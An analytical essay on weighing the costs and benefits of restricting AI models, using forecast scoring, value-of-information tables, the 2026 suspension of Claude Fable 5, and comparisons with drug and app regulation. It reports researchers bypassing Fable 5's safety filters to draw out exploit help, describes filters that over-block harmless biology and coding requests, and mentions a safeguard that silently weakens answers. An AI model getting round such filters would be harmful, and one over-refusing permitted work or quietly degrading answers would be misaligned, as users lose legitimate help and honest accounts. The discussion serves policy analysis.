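The remaining way to judge a forecast is by the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can't work either, because no realistic record would reveal that someone overestimates rare risks. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95% sure that F scores higher than G.

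With ε for G's floor of 1%, the derivation goes like this.

1. The two forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below ε, which make up 1% of the total.
2. For those events, F's average advantage is in proportion to ε under the logarithmic score and to ε² under the Brier score. Over all events, it is in proportion to ε² and ε³.
3. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1.
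4. The number of forecasts needed grows with the variance divided by the square of the advantage, so it is of the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1 ÷ ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

The algebra is correct. Including the constants that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay omits gives about two billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score, so the essay, if anything, underestimates how many are needed.

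Most of the noise arises because F and G forecast different events, so one may happen to get luckier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical 99% of the time, and where they agree, luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under either score. Only about a thousand of those help distinguish the forecasters, the ones about events with a true probability below 1%, so an evaluator who asked only about such events would need about a thousand questions. Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens.

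So overestimates of rare risks are detectable in principle. An evaluator could test whether a forecaster overestimates the risk of rare events such as bank failures or dam collapses. But nobody can assemble 300 independent chances for AI to cause human extinction, and a forecaster who is accurate about dams may be very inaccurate about AI. The case against the forecasts therefore depends mainly on the complaint about reference classes, to which the scoring argument adds little.

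Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give high estimates. More precisely, they write in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the average of one's range, which can be well above the middle. But an expected-loss calculation needs the average. If an analyst thinks the chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the agency should use 2%.

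They set aside the reasons why forecasters might guess too low because, they argue, anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. They also wrote that superforecasters' estimates deserve more trust than AI experts' do, before the 2025 results were available, in which superforecasters did worse on AI progress.

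### Deciding without a number

In reply to the essay's confident rejection of restrictions, one reader pointed out that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. The reader accepts that governments should favour policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but suggests that those policies should also do good if the risk is high.

An agency that ignores forecasts still makes an implicit judgment about the probability of an attack. If it allows the release, it acts as though the chance were below 5%, and if it orders the delay, as though the chance were above 5%. If it allows the release when the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $50 billion, compared with $30 billion for a delay. If it orders the delay when the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is $22 billion, compared with $10 billion for a release.

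This reply is sound, but it proves less than forecasters sometimes want. A decision to release commits the agency only to a probability below the threshold, not to a specific figure such as 0.1% or 4%, and it doesn't make a published estimate of 3% any more reliable. The agency needs to know whether the probability is above or below 5%, and a rough estimate may be good enough for that. If its best guess is 2%, the true probability could be half or twice that without changing the decision.

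People who quote probabilities without saying what probability would justify action can talk past one another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. In the running example, 15% would be three times the level that justifies a delay.

### How disagreement changes the value of a forecast

Experts who disagree about the base rate will also disagree about what the testing team's forecast is worth. The next table varies only the base rate. The team's hit rate stays at 80%, its false-alarm rate at 10%, and the cost of a delay at $20 billion.

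| Base rate | Choice without a forecast | Chance of attack after a warning | Chance of attack after no warning | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 14% | 0.45% | $4.1 billion |
| 5% | Either | 30% | 1.2% | $13.3 billion |
| 10% | Delay | 47% | 2.4% | $8.6 billion |
| 20% | Delay | 67% | 5.3% | 0 |

At 0.1%, even a warning leaves the risk far below the threshold, so the agency would release the model anyway. At 10%, the agency would delay every model if it had no forecast, for an expected loss of $30 billion. With the forecast, it can release the models that get no warning:

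- It avoids an unnecessary delay for 90% of the harmless models, which saves 0.9 × 0.9 × $20 billion, or $16.2 billion.
- It wrongly releases a fifth of the dangerous ones, which costs 0.2 × 0.1 × $380 billion, or $7.6 billion.

The difference is $8.6 billion, and the money comes from lifting restrictions. Someone who takes the danger seriously therefore has more reason to pay for the tests than someone who puts the danger at 2%.

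The forecast is useful at any base rate from about 0.65% to 19%. Within that range, the best policy is to delay after a warning and release otherwise. Two advisers who put the base rate at 1% and 15% would disagree about what to do without the tests, but they should agree once they have the results. The estimated base rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing the decision.

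Real disagreements can be wider than that. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, the sceptical camp's estimate was 0.12% and the concerned camp's was 20%. Suppose two advisers held those views about the attack in the example. The sceptic would release the model even after a warning. The worried adviser would delay it even after a clean report, because the remaining 5.3% risk is just above the threshold. The forecast would be worth nothing to either adviser because it wouldn't change their decision.

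But an agency that found the two equally credible would put the probability at the average of theirs, about 10%, and the forecast would be worth $8.5 billion to it. Tests can therefore be worth far more than they cost to an undecided official, even if they look pointless to everyone who has taken a side in the debate.

The agency's decision and the forecast's value also depend on how the agency combines the estimates. Many forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less influence to the higher number. That method turns 0.12% and 20% into 1.7%, so the agency would release by default, and the forecast would be worth $3.2 billion. The simple average is right if the agency thinks one of the advisers is correct but doesn't know which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence. An agency should choose its method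 before it sees the estimates, so that it can't choose the one that gives the answer it wants.

### Using a range of probabilities

Some analysts prefer to work with every probability that the evidence allows, say anything from 0.1% to 10%, rather than choose a single base rate. *Mathematical details for the imprecise-probability VOI definitions*, a supplement to a paper on decision modelling, gives two ways to calculate the value of information (VOI) from such a range.

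One way to value the forecast is to repeat the ordinary calculation for every admissible probability and report the lowest and highest results, which here are zero and $13.3 billion. Checking only the lowest and highest probabilities would give zero and $8.6 billion, because the maximum falls at the 5% threshold. The supplement proves that small changes in the probabilities can't make the value of perfect information jump as long as the possible losses are bounded, so the guarantee is lost if extinction is treated as an infinite loss.

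The other way is to ask how much the forecast improves the result the agency can guarantee. For each policy, the analyst finds the largest expected loss anywhere in the range, then picks the policy for which it is smallest. Without a forecast, the expected loss could be as high as $50 billion from releasing and $30 billion from delaying, so the agency delays. If it follows the forecast, the largest expected loss is $21.4 billion, so the guaranteed result improves by $8.6 billion.

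Like the ordinary value of information, this value can never be negative. But the losses in this example grow with the base rate, so the method gives the same answer as assuming the top of the range, 10%. If one worried expert persuaded the agency to extend the range to 20%, it would delay every model regardless, and the guaranteed improvement would fall to zero. Whoever sets the upper limit in effect makes the decision, so using this method is more honest than making up a single figure only if someone has to defend that limit in public.

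The team's error rates are also uncertain, and an agency would struggle to narrow them down. Suppose it knew that 20 past models were harmless and that the team had warned about two of them. The estimated false-alarm rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. At the 2% base rate, the forecast stops being useful once the false-alarm rate reaches 31%, so 20 cases aren't quite enough to show that it has any value. The hit rate is even harder to establish because only one model in 50 is dangerous. The agency would need about 500 models to see ten dangerous ones, and it would have to release some of them to find out whether they were dangerous.

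## Counting the direct costs of an unnecessary restriction

In the running example, the one-year delay costs the public $20 billion, and any error in that figure carries over to the threshold. The cost has five possible components, excluding unrecorded costs.

| Direct cost | How to measure it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | What the model is worth to its users beyond the best alternative they still have, minus any extra cost of running it | $9 billion |
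| Delayed benefits | The value that other people lose because products and discoveries reach them later | $6 billion |
| Compliance | Staff time, software and legal advice needed to obey the order | $1 billion |
| Blocked legitimate requests | The number of harmless requests that a filter stops, multiplied by the average loss from each | 0 |
| Harm the system would have prevented | The damage that people would have averted by using the model | $4 billion |

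The first line is $9 billion a year, assuming that 50 million people would each value the new model at $15 a month more than the best one they can still use. This comparison matters a great deal because people who can't use the newest model usually keep using the previous one.

For the second line, suppose the products and treatments that people develop with the model would be worth $156 billion to everyone else if they arrived on time. At a discount rate of 4% a year, they would be worth $150 billion if they arrived a year late. This calculation assumes that the delay postpones the benefits without otherwise reducing them. But a patient who dies during the year never gets the treatment, so an analyst should count such deaths directly.

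The $4 billion in the last line is damage from ordinary cyberattacks that hospitals and companies would have avoided by using the model to repair their software. It counts as a cost of the delay because people bear it whether or not the feared attack is real. Blocked requests add nothing to the total because nobody can send requests to an unreleased model, but they would be the main cost if the agency required a filter instead of a delay.

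### Double counting

The easiest mistake is to count the developer's lost revenue as a separate cost. Suppose customers would have paid $10 of the $15 and kept the other $5 as a benefit. The developer loses $6 billion in revenue, but the $9 billion already includes that money. Counting it again raises the cost to $26 billion and the threshold from 5% to 6.5%.

A fall in the developer's market value has the same problem. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimated how the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 affected the value of its developer, Anthropic. When the suspension ended, the firm's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value 90 days ahead rose from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates matter to shareholders, but they mostly reflect expected profits, some of which would have gone to competitors instead.

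Lost service and delayed benefits can overlap too. A drug company will pay for a model because it hopes to sell the drugs the model helps it discover. If the analyst has already counted what the company would pay, the delayed benefits should include only what patients would gain beyond the price of the drugs. Similarly, defenders could use the model to limit the damage from the feared attack. If the analyst has already lowered the damage estimate to account for this, the analyst can't also count that protection as a cost of the delay.

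Money the developer has already spent on training doesn't count as a direct cost, because a delay can't recover it or make the developer spend it again.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

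Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to word requests that got past some of Fable 5's filters. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency for its opinion, and that the agency replied that users could remove the safeguards.

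The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes spending hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while a source at the company says a 1 p.m. call gave it 90 minutes to do so and no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access without a licence, including foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The blogger Simon Willison, who was running a script to detect the shutdown, recorded it at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

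*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The government gave its reasons in a letter and through officials who spoke to reporters. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger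 model's full hacking abilities. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive refused. A source close to the company denies that it ever refused a fix.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

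*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the controls ended, reports that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it lists, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is a party to the dispute and has a great deal of money at stake, so its tests need outside confirmation.

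Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said that no real fix was possible and that attempting one would only make the model worse for defenders (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the order. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (SC Media, *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*).

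### What the suspension cost

The suspension began three days after the launch, so few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, and all of them could still use Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8. Customers therefore lost the difference in value between the two models. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, but many people with access to a model never choose it.

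Suppose 10 million people would have used Fable 5 each day and valued it at 50 cents a day more than Opus 4.8. Nineteen days without it would cost them $95 million. If they valued the difference at $5 a day, as they might if most were programmers, the cost would be $950 million. Anthropic could narrow this range with its usage records, for example by checking how many customers had switched to Fable 5 by June 12 and how many switched back in July.

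The order formally applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans lost the model too. An analyst should count that loss if the government could have foreseen it, and it easily could have, because a developer can't check millions of passports within hours. Compliance also cost money outside Anthropic. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality.

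The signatories of the open letter were most concerned about the harm that the models would have prevented, and complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. This complaint is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that Fable 5 was not much better than models already on sale. If GPT-5.5 can do nearly the same work, attackers gain little from Fable 5 and defenders lose little without it. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, which lacked many of Fable 5's restrictions and whose users were all defenders. To measure their loss, an analyst would estimate how many more flaws they would have repaired in those weeks with Mythos 5 than with other tools, and how much damage attackers did through those unrepaired flaws.

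The costs also continued after July 1. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that users complained within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. If the filter stays strict for long enough, the losses from blocked requests could exceed those from the 19 days.

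### Was it a false restriction?

The suspension was a false restriction if nobody would have used Fable 5 for a serious attack during those 19 days. Anthropic's tests instead address how much harm the suspension could have prevented. If an attacker could do the same thing with Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, then suspending Fable 5 would have prevented almost nothing even if an attack was on the way. That would mean a low effectiveness in the threshold formula, but it isn't evidence about the probability of an attack. If a suspension prevents 5% of the expected harm instead of 80%, an attack must be 16 times as likely for the suspension to be justified.

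Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, but a determined attacker might have got more. An independent laboratory could settle this by using the bypass on Fable 5 with its original filters, then giving both it and weaker models much harder tasks than those in Amazon's report. The results from the other five companies would also help, since officials say those companies unlocked the model's full abilities and Anthropic says nothing reported so far has done so. The closest thing to a neutral assessment comes from the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, which agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but the public knows of this assessment through Anthropic.

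Anthropic's logs from June 9 to June 12 could show whether anyone used the bypass to prepare an attack. The absence of attacks since July is much weaker evidence, because the new filter blocks the technique.

On the public evidence, the suspension was probably unnecessary, mainly because Anthropic has described specific tests while officials have described only their conclusions. Whether it was a bad decision depends on what the officials knew on June 12. They had an intelligence agency's opinion that the safeguards could fail. That was a reason to investigate urgently, but it would justify switching off the model within hours only if they also had reason to think that failure would give attackers something they didn't already have.

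### The limits on Claude Mythos Preview

Two months earlier, on April 7, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but voluntarily restricted access to it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software, but withheld the model from the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. Others, such as Insurance Journal in *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cites outside tests suggesting that an OpenAI model was just as powerful.

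*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models as equal because they used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

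Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find new flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four false positives.

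A review like this can test the forecast that the model would have dangerous abilities, but it can't show whether anyone would have used them. The lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a weaker model, can't show that either. Epoch AI concludes that if Mythos Preview's abilities were widely available, defenders would probably have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

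The April limits are therefore better supported than the June suspension, and they probably did less harm relative to the protection they gave. The public went without the model for nine weeks, but nobody lost a service they were already using, and many of the defenders who could make the most use of the model had access throughout.

### How often alarms prove false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called needless regulation and concluded that only four deserved the label. In about a third of the 88, including acid rain, the risk was real. In another third, scientists had not settled whether the risk was real. Most of the rest were alarms on which no regulator had acted, or cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

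An agency can't use these figures to estimate how often its own restrictions will prove unnecessary, because the 88 cases came from critics' lists and interviews, not a random sample of regulations. The definition of a false alarm is also strict, requiring that a regulator acted and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Undecided cases are therefore not counted as false alarms, which favours the regulators. False alarms made up one in 22 of all the cases, but roughly one in eight of those where the evidence showed either a real risk or a false alarm.

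The definition also leaves out regulations that cost far more than the small but real risk they prevented. A calculation of expected loss would reveal that mistake. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed risks, but a list of alleged false alarms and a selection of missed risks can't establish how common either is. Their study does show that critics often call a regulation needless without good evidence.

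One of the four confirmed cases was probably a reasonable decision at the time. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at a US army base fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918, and one died. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. The pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could prevent half of a similar loss, the programme was worth $135 million as long as the chance of an epidemic was above 7%. Officials believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, so they had reason to put the chance much higher. However, the $135 million doesn't include the deaths the programme caused or the resources it took away from other health risks.

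### Where to set a filter

Filters make so many decisions that their false alarms are much easier to count. Fable 5's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer could be harmful. When one blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. The loss from a false block is therefore the difference between the two answers, plus any time the user wastes trying again.

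A classifier can only estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, so the developer has to choose a cut-off, the estimated likelihood at which the filter blocks a request. Lowering the cut-off catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent people. Anthropic deliberately sets it low enough to block requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against people who try to trick the filter, because someone who gets slightly past the cut-off only gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic thinks Amazon's researchers got past the cut-off in this way.

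Suppose a model receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day on a sensitive subject, and each false block costs $1. The table compares three cut-offs, first assuming that each harmful request that gets through does $5,000 of damage on average, then $50,000.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Daily loss at $5,000 per miss | Daily loss at $50,000 per miss |
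|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 200 | 50,000 (0.5%) | $1.05 million | $10.05 million |
| Medium | 50 | 200,000 (2%) | $0.45 million | $2.7 million |
| Strict | 10 | 1,000,000 (10%) | $1.05 million | $1.5 million |

At $5,000 per miss, the medium cut-off is best, even though more than 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. Moving from the loose cut-off to the medium one blocks 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra misuse stopped, while moving from the medium cut-off to the strict one blocks 20,000 more. The strict cut-off is therefore worthwhile only if a missed misuse does more than 20,000 times as much damage as a false block.

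A developer might reasonably treat biology more strictly than programming. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter. Blocking biology was less restrictive than a delay for most users, though not for biologists.

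On August 7 Anthropic replaced the biology filter with one that blocked about 85% fewer requests in its tests. By the company's later standard, roughly 85% of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. This figure is a share of blocked requests, so calculating a false-alarm rate would also require knowing how many harmless questions people asked. The new filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't yet use Fable 5 to develop drugs.

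Other published figures have similar limits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% fall in false positives on cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets people use the model to find software flaws. That part of the fall came from changing what the filter was supposed to block, not from making it more accurate. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that a separate safeguard, against using Fable 5 to build competing AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This too is a share of all requests, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic designed that safeguard to weaken the model's answers without telling the user, so people whose harmless requests set it off could not report the mistake.

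A regulator could get a usable rate by having independent experts judge a random sample of requests, including ones the filter allowed. Sampling only blocked requests would show how many blocks were mistaken, but not how much misuse the filter missed.

### Cut-offs in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem when it judges a drug trial. Its usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit will pass. A stricter standard would reject more useless drugs, but also more drugs that work.

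*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses data on the burden of disease in the US to look for the approval standard that minimises the expected harm from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. In the 2015 version, the best standard for pancreatic cancer allows a 27.9% chance of approving an ineffective drug, about eleven times the usual 2.5%. These patients have a terminal illness and no existing therapy, so rejecting a drug that works does them far more harm than approving one that doesn't. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best standard is stricter than 2.5%.

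Advocates of faster approval tend to mention only half of this result. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites the study and calls the FDA "far too conservative" in its subtitle. In this analysis, that is true for pancreatic cancer but false for prostate cancer.

The share of approved drugs that would be useless isn't necessarily 27.9%, because it depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. If half of them work and trials detect 90% of those, about 24% of approved drugs would be useless. That share could rise over time, because a lenient standard would encourage companies to test drugs that are less likely to work. An agency that used the method would have to keep checking how many candidates work.

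The FDA has since become more open to such methods, but it has kept the fixed standard. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the agency's guidance on Bayesian trials still starts its design advice with calibration to the usual error rate. A single limit is easier to enforce and harder for companies to negotiate. But if an AI regulator allowed every filter the same rate of false blocks, the virology filter would probably be too loose or the everyday programming filter too strict.

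## Including costs that are spread out and hard to measure

The $20 billion cost of the delay includes only losses that somebody could record. It leaves out diffuse costs, which fall on so many people, or so far in the future, that nobody reports them in full.

Tornado warnings show how large a diffuse cost can become. When a warning sends a family into the bathroom for half an hour, no agency records the lost time. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) cites an estimate that time spent sheltering costs Americans between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion a year. About three in four tornado warnings are false, so most of that time makes nobody safer.

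### Why diffuse costs go uncounted

Suppose the delay in the running example also has $40 billion of diffuse costs. Split equally among all Americans, that is about $120 each, or 33 cents a day for a year. Few people would notice the loss, and those who did would have little reason to write to the agency about it.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups like this rarely organise. A successful campaign benefits every member of the group, including those who did nothing, so most people leave the work to others. A handful of companies with a lot at stake can organise much more easily. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a policy benefits a few people and spreads its costs across many, the beneficiaries often get their way because everyone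 else barely notices their own share of the costs.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to technology law and concludes that badly designed restrictions end up favouring the established companies they were supposed to control. That seems plausible for licensing and testing rules, which a large developer can afford but a start-up may not be able to. The argument applies less well to an order against a single model, because the developer itself loses heavily and so has good reason to publicise its users' losses along with its own.

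Nobody argues for a product that was never built, because its potential founder may never have had the idea and its potential customers don't know what they are missing. Other costs are missed because they arrive late. An analyst who counts only the next five years of costs from a one-year delay will leave out a treatment that reaches patients in 2041 instead of 2040. Discounting doesn't justify leaving it out, because at 4% a year a benefit 15 years away keeps more than half its value.

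### Diffuse harms go uncounted too

AI systems can also do harm that nobody records. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes harm as a chain in which a capability is built, spreads, and is used, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. In one example, someone uses AI to make fake election material, voters come to believe false things, and the country becomes less stable. It is much harder to put a monetary value on the harm done when voters stop believing real videos than to count the fake ones.

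The victims of eroded trust aren't organised either. Each person loses a little, the damage builds up over years, and nobody can prove which model caused it. The harm in the paper's example, where people gradually lose control to AI decision-makers, is even harder to record because it may not happen on any particular day.

Leaving out diffuse effects can make the threshold for restriction, C ÷ (e × L), either too low or too high. If an agency leaves diffuse costs out of C, the threshold is too low and it restricts too often, while leaving diffuse harms out of L has the opposite effect. If both totals should be twice as large, the errors cancel and the threshold is correct. An analyst who adds only the diffuse effects that favor one side may therefore end up further from the truth than one who adds none.

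L covers only harm that follows from the feared attack, such as years of public fear afterwards. Other diffuse harm, such as the loss of trust caused by fake videos, would occur whether or not anyone carried out an attack. A delay postpones that harm along with the model's benefits, so the agency should subtract it from C. For both the harm and the benefits, only the difference from what people can already do with older models counts.

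### Asking people what they would accept

One way to value a service that people get cheaply or free is to ask how much money they would want to give it up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this in March 2026 with 1,908 American users of tools like ChatGPT and Claude. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to go without all such tools for a month. The researchers built a demand curve from the share of people who refused each amount.

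About half of users would have accepted $11.40. The average was $124.50 because some people wanted far more, and 12% refused even $500. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. The researchers cite an estimate that these tools earned $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in 2025, so most of the value would not appear in company accounts. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

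The total depends heavily on the users with the highest valuations. If every user had the median valuation, the total would be only $16 billion. The researchers cap each person's loss at $500 a month, which pushes their estimate down. But the answers were hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. Ugarov warns that surveys asking what people would pay for better weather warnings often produce inflated values for this reason.

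An agency can't use the $172 billion as the cost of delaying one model, because people would still have the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use several tools don't value AI significantly more than people who use one, which may mean that the tools are close substitutes. But the survey can help check the running example's $9 billion estimate for lost service. That estimate assumes each user loses $15 a month, about an eighth of what the average user would want for giving up AI altogether. The $15 seems high but not absurd. The agency could test it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month.

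This kind of survey can't measure the value of things people have never had. The researchers also leave out company profits and wider effects such as addiction, lost expertise and changes in the pace of scientific discovery. Including some of these would lower the total.

### Valuing a product that arrives late

US regulators and courts delayed voice messaging by five to seven years, and regulators delayed mobile phones by seven to ten. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates what people lost during the delays, using demand for the two services after they went on sale.

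1. Estimate how demand responds to price. Sales in 18 states between 1991 and 1994 suggest that a 1% price rise cut subscriptions by about 1.6%.
2. Find the price at which nobody would subscribe. The average price was about $8 a month. If demand falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at about $13.
3. Add up what subscribers gain. The keenest would have paid $5 more than the price and the least keen nothing more, so the average gain is $2.50 a month. For 16 million subscribers, that comes to $480 million a year.

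Hausman treats this as a minimum, because some customers would probably have paid much more than $13. His main estimate, which assumes a curved demand line, is $1.27 billion, and another reasonable assumption gives $2.1 billion. The three figures vary by a factor of four because they rest on different assumptions about what customers would do at prices nobody has charged.

Hausman estimates the loss for mobile phones at $24 billion to $50 billion a year, based on mid-1990s demand. Phones would have been worse and more expensive in 1983, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate for that year to between $17 billion and $34 billion, in 1994 dollars.

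The regulators could hardly have predicted this. When AT&T broke up in the early 1980s, it expected the country to have about a million mobile subscribers in 1999. By the end of 1996 there were 42 million. An analyst who used that forecast to estimate the cost of delay would have got a tiny fraction of the real figure. But Hausman chose two services that succeeded. AT&T's Picturephone failed, and delaying it would have cost the public very little. An agency considering an untested product should average the cost of delay over successes and failures, and it can't estimate that average from Hausman's two examples.

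In a comment published with the paper, the economist Ariel Pakes found the lower estimates believable and said they should worry the regulator. He added that policymakers who ignore these losses in effect assume they are zero. But he objected that Hausman never asks whether the delays did any good, such as preventing one company from dominating a market. Hausman was not a neutral observer, since he had testified for local telephone companies in a related dispute with the regulator.

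Pakes also notes that Hausman's method works only after a product has gone on sale. Economists can sometimes estimate demand earlier from a product's characteristics, though Pakes says this is often difficult. An AI agency could still use Hausman's method after a delay. Once a delayed model was released, the agency could estimate from sales and usage roughly what the public had missed, and use that figure when it considered delaying another.

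### Counting products that never appear

A rule can also prevent products from existing. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) looks for this effect in data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The paper's model of the market implies that in the long run users would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

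The loss is so large because developers can't tell which apps will succeed. Imagine 1,000 planned apps, ten of which would become hits. If developers knew which ten, a rule that made half the apps unprofitable would remove 500 failures and no hits. If they had no idea, about five of the 500 lost apps would have been hits. The second case seems closer to what happened, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps.

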